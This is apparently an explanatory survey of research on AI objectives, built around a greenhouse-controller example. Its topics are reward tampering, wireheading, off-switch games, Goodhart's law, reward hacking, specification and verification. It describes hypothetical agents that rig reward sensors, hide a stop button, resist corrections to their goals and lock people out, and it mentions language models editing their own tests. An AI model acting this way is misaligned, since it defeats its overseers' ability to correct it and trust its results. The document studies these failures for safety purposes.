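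*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that an agent's ability to edit itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of an edit and judges them by its present utility function. An agent without foresight might overwrite the target file to save disk space, since it wouldn't predict any change in its later behaviour. The paper's example of an agent that fails the second condition is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and enters a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. From then on, it only has to stop people from undoing the change.

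The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues compares several designs in a small grid world. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but one setting initially rewards rocks and another penalises diamonds. The agent can reverse either setting by standing on it. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both settings.

| What the agent maximises | What it does about the settings | What it collects |
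|---|---|---|
| The rewards it will receive | makes both positive | rocks and diamonds |
| Its present reward function, foreseeing that a correction would change its later actions | avoids the user and leaves the settings alone | rocks |
| Its present reward function, planning as if its later actions will follow it too | doesn't avoid the user or touch the settings | diamonds, once corrected |
| The user's intended reward function, which it has to learn | visits the user as soon as possible | diamonds |

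Everitt and colleagues analyse each design by drawing a diagram of what can cause what. An agent can have an incentive to change something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to the quantity it maximises. Such a chain does not guarantee an incentive, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

An agent that judges its plans by its present reward function has no incentive to switch to an easier one. But if it foresees corrections to that function, it has an incentive to prevent them, as the second row shows. If the owner plans to lower the target to 18 degrees in October, a controller that foresees the change might hide her keyboard in September. A controller that ignores the coming change won't hide the keyboard, but it might buy a month's fuel for 21 degrees the day before she lowers the target. Everitt and colleagues think the choice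 between the two kinds of agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the objective from accidents or to let the user change it.

Their result for the design that ignores corrections assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if people can read the function, because the agent could then edit the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

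Similar problems arise with Hibbard's approach if the world model can change. Suppose the objective reads the model's belief about two possible states as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and retraining reverses the order of the numbers. The objective would then reward the opposite behaviour, though nothing in the world had changed. A system that foresees this may try to prevent retraining. Under similar assumptions, a system that ignores the effects of retraining has no incentive to interfere with the model, but someone still has to make sure the objective interprets the model's beliefs correctly.

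### Reward as evidence

Owners can't always write down what they want, so they may have to convey it through scores or corrections. A system can treat a score as the thing to maximise or as evidence of something else, as the controller in the first section did when it worked out from a score of −2 that its target was 17 or 21.

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) that human minds treat reward as evidence of what is valuable. He compares it to sight, where a signal from the retina informs us about an object's distance but isn't the distance itself. A reward you produce yourself is then misleading evidence, like an optical illusion you can discount because you know its source. He concludes that a rational agent that treats reward as evidence wouldn't wirehead. The agent still needs signals that aren't systematically misleading. For example, if healthy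 eating is what matters but the signal responds to sugar, the agent won't learn the right values.

Dewey designed an agent called a value learner, which considers many possible utility functions and weights each by its probability given the agent's history. *Value learners and wireheading* explains that the agent has to judge an action by the utility function it will have afterwards. The paper argues that the agent still can't use a physical act to make its function easier to satisfy, because the function changes by an abstract rule of inference, which already determines what counts as evidence.

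But the agent can still produce false evidence if the rule accepts it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows how a natural rule fails. Suppose a chess program is unsure what its owner values. It assigns probability 2/3 to the correct hypothesis, that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth +1. Under both hypotheses, a neutral position is worth 0.

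The program could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. If its rule assumes that reported rewards are accurate, it will take a reward of 1 after a loss as proof of the second hypothesis, under which the loss counts as +1. The program can predict this, and +1 is better than the 0 it expects from a neutral position, so it loses and rigs the sensor.

This happens in general with that rule. Everitt and Hutter prove that

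Σᵤ C(u | s, r) u(s) = r

where C(u | s, r) is the probability the agent gives to utility function u after receiving reward r in state s. The average utility after learning always equals the reported reward, so the value learner chooses exactly as a reward maximiser would.

Their solution compares two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report reward r in state s, and C(r | s) is the probability that r is the true utility of that state, given the agent's uncertainty about what the owner values. The agent may take an action only if the two are equal for every reward in every state that might follow, so nobody has to list the ways to rig a sensor. After an honest loss, B and C both give −1 a probability of 2/3 and +1 a probability of 1/3. With the rigged sensor, B gives +1 a probability of 1 while C still gives it 1/3, so the agent can't choose that action.

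For the actions that remain, the expected value depends on the agent's current beliefs about what the owner values. Losing is worth −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards it gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk, where your belief about whether there is milk should change when you see it, not when you decide to look.

They also tested the idea in a simulation with 20 states, combining five situations with four ways the sensor could treat the reward. A reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor reported the maximum. The constrained agent chose among the permitted states, and under most settings all of these were honest. The test is small, and the theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward. Designers also have to know some honest states in advance to make the two predictions match, and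 it isn't clear how closely they must match.

### Asking before acting

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share the same payoff, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to infer it from what the person does. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a version of this called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

In such a game, the machine can have a reason to let someone switch it off. Suppose a greenhouse assistant is considering a new pesticide. It estimates a 60% chance that the owner would value the result at +10 and a 40% chance that she would value it at −10. It can spray at once, do nothing, or announce its plan and let her stop it.

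- Spraying at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Letting a well-informed owner decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the spraying exactly when it would be harmful.

The assistant gains 4 by leaving the off switch to her. The gain comes from her information, so it shrinks if she makes mistakes or if the assistant is already fairly sure whether the action is good. If p is the probability that the action is good and e is the probability that she decides wrongly, whether the action is good or bad, letting her decide is worth 10(p − e), while acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1).

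| Chance that spraying is good | Act at once | Defer to an owner who never errs | Defer to an owner who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

When acting is better than doing nothing, deferring is better still as long as the owner's chance of making a mistake, e, is less than the assistant's, 1 − p. So an assistant that is 95% sure won't defer to an owner who errs 10% of the time, and the calculation gives no protection if the assistant is wrong to be that sure.

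It also assumes that the assistant interprets the owner's behaviour correctly. Suppose the assistant hides the stop button so that she can't press it. If it assumes she would always stop a bad plan, it may take her silence as approval. It then predicts a value of 10 from hiding the button, compared with 6 from honestly deferring, though the true value of hiding it is only 2. The chess program made the same mistake, and Everitt and Hutter warn that methods which infer goals from human behaviour are vulnerable to it.

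Everitt and colleagues (2019) explain why this is hard to fix. The intended reward never appears in the data, so the system can't learn from the data alone how a person's behaviour relates to it. The designer has to specify that relation. Designers often assume that people pick better options more often than worse ones, but this doesn't hold for people whose behaviour the system has manipulated. If the specified relation is wrong, the system may also treat a real correction as uninformative.

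If the relation is correct and a few further assumptions hold, the assistant's only remaining incentive is to make the owner's signals more informative. This is usually welcome because it leads the assistant to ask questions. But it could also lead the assistant to interrogate her by force, because learning her preferences might help it satisfy them later.

In another design, the system pursues the objective its owner would have set if the system had followed a fixed, harmless policy. It then gains nothing by silencing her, because that objective depends on what she would have done without the interference. But the system may ignore a real instruction if it predicts that she wouldn't have given it under the harmless policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest letting people switch off this kind of learning, which the system would have no incentive to prevent.

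Early assistance games were very small because planning for many possible goals takes a lot of computation. AssistanceZero, which Laidlaw and colleagues presented in 2025, handles a Minecraft game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant helps a person build a structure without seeing the plan. A neural network predicts the person's next actions and the rewards, and a search procedure based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, uses these predictions to choose the assistant's moves. AssistanceZero outperformed model-free reinforcement learning and imitation, and in a study with human participants, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. This is evidence that a system can plan usefully with an uncertain objective. The study did not test whether the assistant would leave an off switch alone.

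### Can observations separate a message from its meaning?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that treating reward as evidence won't stop an advanced agent from tampering. Suppose the greenhouse owner reads the thermometer every evening and sends the system a high score if it shows 21. She means that the air should be warm. The argument can be set out as follows:

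1. The system learns from observations, such as these scores, what its goal is.
2. It is good at forming hypotheses, so it considers both that the goal is warm air and that the goal is the sending of a high score.
3. Warm air and high scores have always occurred together, so both hypotheses fit its experience, and no observation can refute the second.
4. Its initial assumptions don't strongly favour warm air.
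5. It can get high scores without warm air, for example by using the lamp, at an acceptable cost.
6. It therefore has an incentive to interfere with how it gets its scores.

The danger to people also depends on the system being able to overcome anyone who tries to stop it. Someone might switch the lamp off, so keeping everyone out of the greenhouse could be the most reliable way to keep the scores high.

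An experiment wouldn't settle which hypothesis is true. Suppose the system uses the lamp for a day, the air stays cold and it receives a high score. If the system assumes that scores are accurate, the high score is evidence that the goal isn't warm air. If it allows for tampering, both hypotheses predict the high score and their probabilities stay the same. Everitt and Hutter noticed the same problem in their proposal, where a utility function that values the reported reward fits any reward the agent could receive.

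They suggest that this function might start with such a low probability that it never matters. Whether that is enough depends on how much tampering interferes with the intended goal. Suppose heating succeeds in 95% of attempts, and p is the probability that high scores are the goal. Heating alone is worth 0.95 on either hypothesis. Heating with the lamp on is still worth 0.95 if the goal is warm air, but 1 if the goal is a high score, so the system will add the lamp even if p is tiny. But if the lamp makes the temperature harder to control and heating then succeeds only 90% of the time, using both is worth 0.9 + 0.1p, which is better than 0.95 only if p is above 0.5. A low initial probability therefore gives good protection against tampering that would damage the intended goal, such as locking out the owner who waters the plants, but little against tampering that seems to leave that goal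 unaffected.

De Font-Reaulx's optical illusion suggests another reply, that a system can discount a high score if it knows the lamp produced it. But this works only if the system already treats the score as a measure of something else, which Cohen and colleagues say it can't learn from observations. A system that isn't sure what its scores mean might still be cautious, since it has some reason to avoid irreversible actions until it learns more. But waiting has less value if no further observation can help.

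Cohen and colleagues discuss several other ways to avoid the problem, such as building agents that consider only the near future, imitate people or avoid risk, but they have concerns about each. Their argument concerns an idealised agent that forms hypotheses about its goal and plans accordingly. Turner's doubts and the experiments with o3 bear on the separate question of whether training on reward produces networks that do this.

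A planner whose objective is the predicted air temperature doesn't have to infer its goal from scores, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Instead, its designer has to distinguish the part of its world model that represents the air temperature from the part that represents a reading, even though the reading has so far always matched the temperature.

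## What goes wrong when the quantity is defined badly?

Even if the greenhouse planner aims at the real air temperature and never tampers with the thermometer, it may disappoint its owner, because she wants tomatoes. Researchers use the term "specification problem" for the gap between the quantity someone defined and what they wanted. This gap affects planners and reward learners alike.

Suppose the owner has noticed that taller plants bear more fruit. Height is easy to measure, so she asks the system for the tallest possible plants. Height is a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the one she cares about. The system decides how many doses of nitrogen fertiliser to give each week.

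| Doses per week | Height | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 cm | 4 kg |
| 1 | 120 cm | 7 kg |
| 2 | 140 cm | 8 kg |
| 3 | 160 cm | 6 kg |
| 4 | 180 cm | 2 kg |

A planner that knows these heights gives four doses from the start, and the owner harvests half the tomatoes she would have had without fertiliser. A learner rewarded for height reaches four doses more slowly. If it adds a dose every season while the plants keep getting taller, the harvest first doubles from 4 to 8 kg and then falls sharply. The fault lies in defining the objective as height, since the tape measure is accurate throughout and the planner's predictions are all correct.

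Because the learner is slow, the owner has a chance to notice the decline, but she may have stopped weighing the tomatoes after two good changes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) warns of the same danger in training, where early success can lead people to trust a proxy that later fails.

### Goodhart's law

According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Charles Goodhart made a remark about monetary economics that others later reworded and popularised as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind this effect in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains how they differ.

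The fertiliser is an example of extremal Goodhart. Height and harvest rise together up to two doses, the most the owner had experience with. The system then goes beyond two doses, where taller plants produce a smaller harvest. This reversal is hard to anticipate because there is no sign of it at the lower doses.

Regressional Goodhart is milder. It occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. Suppose the owner compares tomato varieties by a score that equals the true harvest plus a random error, and the harvest and the error follow bell curves with the same spread. A variety that scores 4 kg above average can be expected to yield only 2 kg above average. The top scorer is still her best choice, and she can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to discount its score.

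In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other. Warm summers might make plants both taller and more fruitful. A system could also make them taller by shading them, since plants stretch towards light, but this wouldn't produce more fruit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned reward model may give long answers higher scores, and selecting answers by those scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

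Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone manipulates the proxy on purpose, such as a gardener who is paid by the centimetre of plant height and ties up limp stems. The models in the 2022 paper were thought too weak to do this. Language models, including the two from Redwood Research, have since learned to edit their own tests.

How much damage a proxy does also depends on how often it is badly wrong. Suppose 1,000 planting plans yield 5 kg on average and never more than 10 kg, and forecasts are usually within 1 kg. Picking the plan with the best forecast works well. But if a misplaced decimal point makes one forecast 50 kg too high, the system picks that plan, whose harvest is probably ordinary. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the error distribution,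 meaning how common very large errors are. They call the law weak when over-optimising is merely useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful, as it was with the last two doses of fertiliser.

### When improving a proxy can never do harm

Skalse and colleagues asked when it is completely safe to optimize a proxy. They call a proxy and a true objective hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. If they are unhackable, switching to a policy that scores better on the proxy cannot make the true result worse.

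Their example is a robot that cleans some of three rooms. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because a set of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is never worth less to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the attic is worth 1 to the owner and the other two rooms are worth 2.

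Ignoring differences in value can also be harmless if the differences are small enough. A proxy that counts all rooms equally is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy still ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone, and the owner loses 0.5.

These cases are safe only if the robot must either clean a room or leave it uncleaned. Suppose instead that the robot can also clean a room with some probability, and that its proxy is again the one that ignores the kitchen.

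| Policy | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clean the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen always | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. If the available policies include some policy and every slight variation of it, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score.

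A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. When two sets of weights point in different directions, some small change in those frequencies raises one total and lowers the other. Any set of policies that allows small changes in every direction allows this one. Limiting the system to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't rule out such a change, because small changes in every direction are still possible.

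With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reports an exception missing from the original theorem, which occurs when the policies' frequencies all lie on a single line. But the designer still has to find the proxy, and she can't check it without knowing how the true objective ranks the policies, which the proxy was meant to make unnecessary.

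The proof compares rankings and doesn't depend on learning, so it applies equally to a planner that chooses between policies by a total of this kind. It also undermines the hope that a narrow task is safe because it leaves out wider values. The objective "clean the attic" is still a proxy for everything else the owner wants, including that the attic isn't damaged.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of a hackable objective is arguably too strict. Under it, a dishwashing robot's objective is hackable if the robot could neglect the dishes and solve climate change instead, since that would score low on the proxy and high on the true objective. A robot is unlikely to discover this behaviour. The researchers also concede that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. In experiments they cite by Pan and colleagues, optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to hacking in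 five of nine settings.

### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a looser standard. Designers usually picture some ordinary behaviour and pick a measure that tracks their goal under that behaviour. The paper calls this behaviour the "base policy", and counts a measure as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does.

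In one traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers, and the true goal is to keep total commuting time low. Average speed is a sensible proxy because faster traffic ordinarily means shorter commutes. But a system trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely while the cars on the ramps never finished their commutes.

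Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five of their environments. The true rewards below are medians, and higher is better.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Optimised for the proxy | Optimised for the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | rewards average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
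| Insulin doses (thousands) | puts cost before health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | uses a less reliable reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | counts plants that only look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

Penalising the system for entering situations that are rare under the base policy prevented most of this damage. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) argues, however, that the method's guarantee is weak if the proxy is the worst one that fits the observed correlation.

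### Can people write down what they want?

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether people who weren't AI experts specify goals more accurately than rewards, as one might expect because goals are part of everyday speech. The study used three simulated tasks: a robot that moves a suitcase, a robot that stacks blocks, and a self-driving car that carries a passenger and has to recharge. Each task had six or seven conditions that could be true or false and four or five possible actions.

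In the main study, 15 participants watched a video of each task and wrote specifications that would produce the same behaviour. For a goal, they ticked the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward, they filled in a table of points for taking an action while a fact is true, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. The researchers compared each goal with the correct list of facts. They also computed the best behaviour under each reward table and checked whether it matched the video.

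| Study | Specifications of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 45 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos highlight facts that stop being true | 15 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Points for facts only, suitcase task only | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The most common mistake with goals was to include intermediate steps instead of describing only the final state. Participants ticked "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot puts it down before the end, which made the goal impossible to achieve. The gap disappeared in a follow-up with only five people, in which the videos highlighted which facts became false. A second follow-up, with 15 people, removed actions from the reward table and also found no difference.

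The scoring also favoured rewards. A reward table counted as correct even if it made the filmed behaviour only one of several equally good options, while a goal that left out a necessary fact counted as wrong. Without those ambiguous tables, the figure for rewards in the main study drops to 37.8%.

Another 15 participants did the reverse task. They read a specification and picked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93.3% of the time with goals and 91.1% with rewards.

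The study by Rani and colleagues does not support the idea that people specify goals more accurately than rewards, but it suggests that they strongly prefer using goals. In the main study, 86.7% of participants found goals easier to specify and 73.3% found them more intuitive. Rewards took about 80% longer to write and felt more demanding, scoring 12.7 on a 20-point workload scale compared with 9.4 for goals. In a small pilot, one participant said of the reward table, "I don't understand, I'm very bad at this." Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary because the tasks were simple and involved no chance, and because uncontrolled factors such as fatigue could have affected the results. The samples were also small.

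Experts also make mistakes. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 30 people with training in reinforcement learning designed a reward for an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The experts assigned a number to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

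A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise was correct, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of the experts added hints, such as points for not being thirsty, and 53% submitted reward functions for which the policy earning the most reward failed the task in at least some layouts.

Most of the experts had ranked the four conditions by how good they seemed, without working out how the points would add up. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at nearly every step. Another expert said aloud that giving points for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, then submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for it.

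This is some evidence for explicit objectives. The hints were meant to help a learner, and a planner that can predict the consequences of drinking doesn't need them. But the experts in the experiment were given a well-defined measure of success, and Booth and colleagues point out that defining such a measure is often hard in itself.

### Pointing at a quantity inside a learned model

A designer who knows exactly what she wants still has to find the part of a learned world model that represents it, which Byrnes expects to be hard. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on the alignment forum LessWrong, argues that such a part may not even exist.

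People care about things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. In statistical terms, these things are latent variables in a person's model of the world. People care about how these things really are, not just about their own estimates, so an AI system should aim at the things themselves. But a latent variable is defined only within its model, and the system's model may contain nothing that corresponds to it. An extreme case is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, no fact about the world would satisfy the wish.

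More ordinary concepts can become ambiguous too. Our greenhouse owner may think of her plants as having a single property, vigour, that shows in their height, green leaves and fruit. A more accurate model would have separate variables for nitrogen, root health and flowering. "Vigour" was unambiguous while these rose and fell together. At four doses of fertiliser, the plants are tall and green but bear almost no fruit, and she may have no clear answer to whether they are vigorous.

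This leaves the system to plan either with the owner's model, in which vigour is well defined but the predictions are poor, or with its own model, which predicts well but has no such variable. Asking her to rank pictures of possible results doesn't solve the problem, because she can only judge what she notices. In the essay's example, an AI system shows people pictures of different worlds, and they give low ranks to worlds with mass graves in the news. The system may conclude that they want mass killings kept out of the news.

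Some concepts are easier to find in a learned model than others. According to the essay, an alien with a very different model would still recognise trees as a recurring pattern, because examining one tree helps to predict others. Air temperature is probably similar. It is less clear that a learned model would contain anything close to "what the owner would approve of if she understood the consequences". A model can lack even simple variables. The encoder that Strohm and colleagues tested, for example, left out the positions of the objects to be moved.

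### Requirements that a computer can check

Engineers who build safety-critical systems often write requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The owner might demand that the air always stay between 15 and 30 degrees, and that whenever the soil is dry, the system water it within two hours. In symbols:

G(15 ≤ T ≤ 30) ∧ G(dry → F≤2h watered)

G means "at every moment from now on", F≤2h means "at some moment in the next two hours", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". Every term has an exact meaning, so a program can check a plan against the formula. If the soil dries out at 10:00 and the planned watering is at 12:30, the plan fails the check.

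A precise formula can still fail to capture what the owner wants. A system can satisfy the second half by keeping the beds flooded, because the requirement applies only when the soil is dry. She can prevent this by adding G(¬waterlogged), where ¬ means "not", but she has to anticipate the problem. The formula also doesn't specify what the system should do when it can't meet every part. If the vents can't keep the air below 30 degrees, for example, the formula treats 31 degrees and 50 degrees as equally bad.

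*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches that build on this kind of checking. They combine three components:

- a world model of the system and its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee could be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Suppose the greenhouse falls below 15 degrees only if both its main and backup heaters fail on the same night. In the world model, the main heater fails on one night in 1,000 and the backup on one in 100, independently. Both then fail on one night in 100,000, so the verifier can certify that the chance of a cold night in a year is below 0.4%.

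One objection is that the difficulty has moved into writing the model and the specification. If both greenhouse heaters run on the same power line, and that line fails on one night in 1,000, the chance of a cold night in a year is about 31%. The verifier's proof is still correct, but it applies to a greenhouse with two power lines. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly argue that adding constraints to reinforcement learning only shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints.

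*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes the part of the objection about the model precise by extending the theorem of Skalse and colleagues from wrong rewards to wrong predictions. If the policy set leaves room to vary a policy slightly in every direction, some pair of policies will rank in opposite orders under a false model and in the real world, unless the two rankings are identical or one of them rates every policy as equally good. Unlike with rewards, restricting the system to a finite list of policies doesn't ensure that a useful safe model exists.

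The paper also gives a limit within which the disagreement stays small. Let δ be the model's largest error about the probability of any event after a single action, and let each step earn between 0 and 1. The model and reality never prefer opposite policies by more than ε each as long as the effective planning horizon is at most

H = [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

For ε = 1, the most a single step can earn, an error of one percentage point gives a safe horizon of 11 steps. Extending that horizon to 101 steps requires a model 100 times more accurate. This is a worst-case limit for small, fully observable worlds, and many flawed models will do better. Still, it suggests that a guarantee over a year of hourly decisions would need a very accurate model or a very forgiving specification.

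Supporters of guaranteed safety can answer that the model doesn't have to be complete. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the model to cover only the effects that matter to the specification, and recommends overestimating them where possible. A cautious engineer unsure about the power supply would assume that both heaters could fail together, and the verifier would then not certify the design. A safety specification also only has to exclude unacceptable outcomes, rather than rank every outcome as an objective does. Because the assumptions are written down, an electrician can read them and object.

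This reply is convincing for greenhouses, where engineers know which variables matter. It is weaker for a requirement such as "do no serious harm to anyone", which depends on the concepts that *The Pointers Problem* describes. Writing down the assumptions makes a mistake easier to find, but somebody still has to recognise it.

Language models can turn a sentence into a formula, so they might take over the writing, but Rani and colleagues doubt that people's instructions contain enough information. "Don't let the plants get cold at night" doesn't specify a temperature, when night begins or whether a brief dip matters, so the language model has to fill these in. Its formula may be grammatically correct and still set the limit at 5 degrees when the owner meant 15.

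Their participants picked the behaviour that matched a specification more than 90% of the time, but in the main study they wrote correct specifications less than half the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because choosing from three videos is easier than filling in a table, but they suggest a way to divide the work. A language model could draft the formula, a planner could simulate its consequences, and the owner could approve or reject the result. She would probably reject a simulation in which the plants freeze, but she might approve one in which they look healthy above ground while their roots rot in soil that never dries.

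## Is it safer to aim at a target value, or at no goal, than at a maximum?

When the greenhouse owner asked for the tallest possible plants, the system gave them four doses of fertiliser and she harvested 2 kg of tomatoes. If she had asked for plants 140 cm tall, it would have given two doses and she would have harvested 8 kg, the most that any dose produces. Height is an equally crude proxy for yield in both cases, but she had tried up to two doses herself, so she knew what 140 cm plants were like. When she asked for the maximum, the system grew plants to heights she had never seen, where Goodhart's law has the worst effects.

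Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads a project that designs agents around such targets, which its members call aspirations. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that receives a world model and the values that one or more quantities should have on average. The design does not rely on the assumption that more of a quantity is better.

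### Hitting a target on average

For a single quantity, the algorithm repeats five steps:

1. For each action, compute the lowest and highest totals that the system could still expect after taking it.
2. Give each action its own target, which is the current target if it lies in that range and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
3. Pick one action whose target is no higher than the current one and another whose target is no lower.
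4. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current target.
5. Carry out the action, see what happens and pass a new target on to the next step.

Suppose a robot has to fetch 6 sacks of compost. The garden centre has 4 left, and the wholesaler sells exactly 10 at a time. The two actions have targets of 4 and 10, so the robot goes to the wholesaler with probability

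(6 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 1/3

and to the garden centre with probability 2/3. The expected number of sacks is 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 10 = 6, though the robot never comes home with 6. Once it has set off, its target is 4 or 10, depending on where it is going.

Passing the target on is more complicated when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose the robot instead phones a supplier who is equally likely to send a large van or a small one. The robot can take 6 to 14 sacks from the large van and 0 to 4 from the small one, so before the van arrives, the lowest average it can arrange is 3 and the highest is 9. Its target of 6 is halfway between them. When the robot sees which van has come, it keeps the same relative position by setting a new target halfway between the least and the most it can take from that van. The new target is 10 for the large van and 2 for the small one, which still average 6.

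If the world model is correct and the first target is achievable, this procedure is guaranteed to produce an average total equal to the target. The proof works backwards from the last step, using the fact that neither the random choice nor the rescaling changes the expected total. An upside-down learner also takes a desired total as its command, but it imitates recorded behavior and has no such guarantee.

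The guarantee covers only the average. The robot takes 2 sacks from a van that could have supplied 4, although taking 4 from the small van and 8 from the large one would have given the same average with half the spread. The designers give the example of a system told to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature, which could get the average right by choosing at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm avoids this where it can by keeping each action's target close to the current one.

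### Several quantities and some freedom

A target can also cover several quantities at once. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten apples and oranges, in any mixture, for at most one euro each. The acceptable combinations form a region, and the system's expected totals must fall inside it. At each step, the system mixes a freely chosen action with others that pull the expected totals back towards the region.

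Aiming at target values lets the owner ask for average water use of no more than 10 litres a day, which no reward function could capture. But she would have to name a harvest she would accept instead of asking for the largest one. She could also ask for a 95% chance that the seedlings survive and at most a 1% chance of a flood.

Usually only one or a few policies reach a maximum, while many reach a target. Dima and colleagues propose using safety criteria to choose among them. One criterion, the disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the system could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. Another measures how far its behaviour departs from a default, such as what people normally do. They advise against strictly minimising any of these measures, because a safety criterion can be badly defined too. The system should instead choose at random, with safer actions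 more likely.

The designers' own tests show that a sensible criterion can easily lead to extreme behavior. In one, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. The moderate solution is two a day, but a criterion meant to keep the agent's targets away from extremes made it pick six on each of the first two days. A similar criterion made it do nothing for four days, so it had to pick at the maximum rate at the end. Both criteria are based only on the next step, and the designers have since turned to ones that include later steps.

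### Satisficers and quantilizers

A satisficer accepts any plan that it expects to reach some threshold. A threshold constrains a system less than a target value does, since a system told to grow plants at least 140 cm tall can still grow them to 180 cm. A satisficer may also build a maximiser, because maximising is a good way to pass a threshold.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is meant to avoid this. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of her work, explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as how likely a person would be to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If people would hardly ever build a maximiser, a quantilizer is unlikely to build one either.

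Suppose that one week in 1,000, a gardener would choose a plan that causes €2,000 of damage, an average of €2 a week. A maximiser whose objective ignores the damage will choose this plan every time if it has the highest score. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses only from the best-scoring tenth of what the gardener might do. Even if the ruinous plan is in that tenth, it makes up at most 0.001/0.1, or 1%, of it, so the expected damage is at most €20. In general,

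Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

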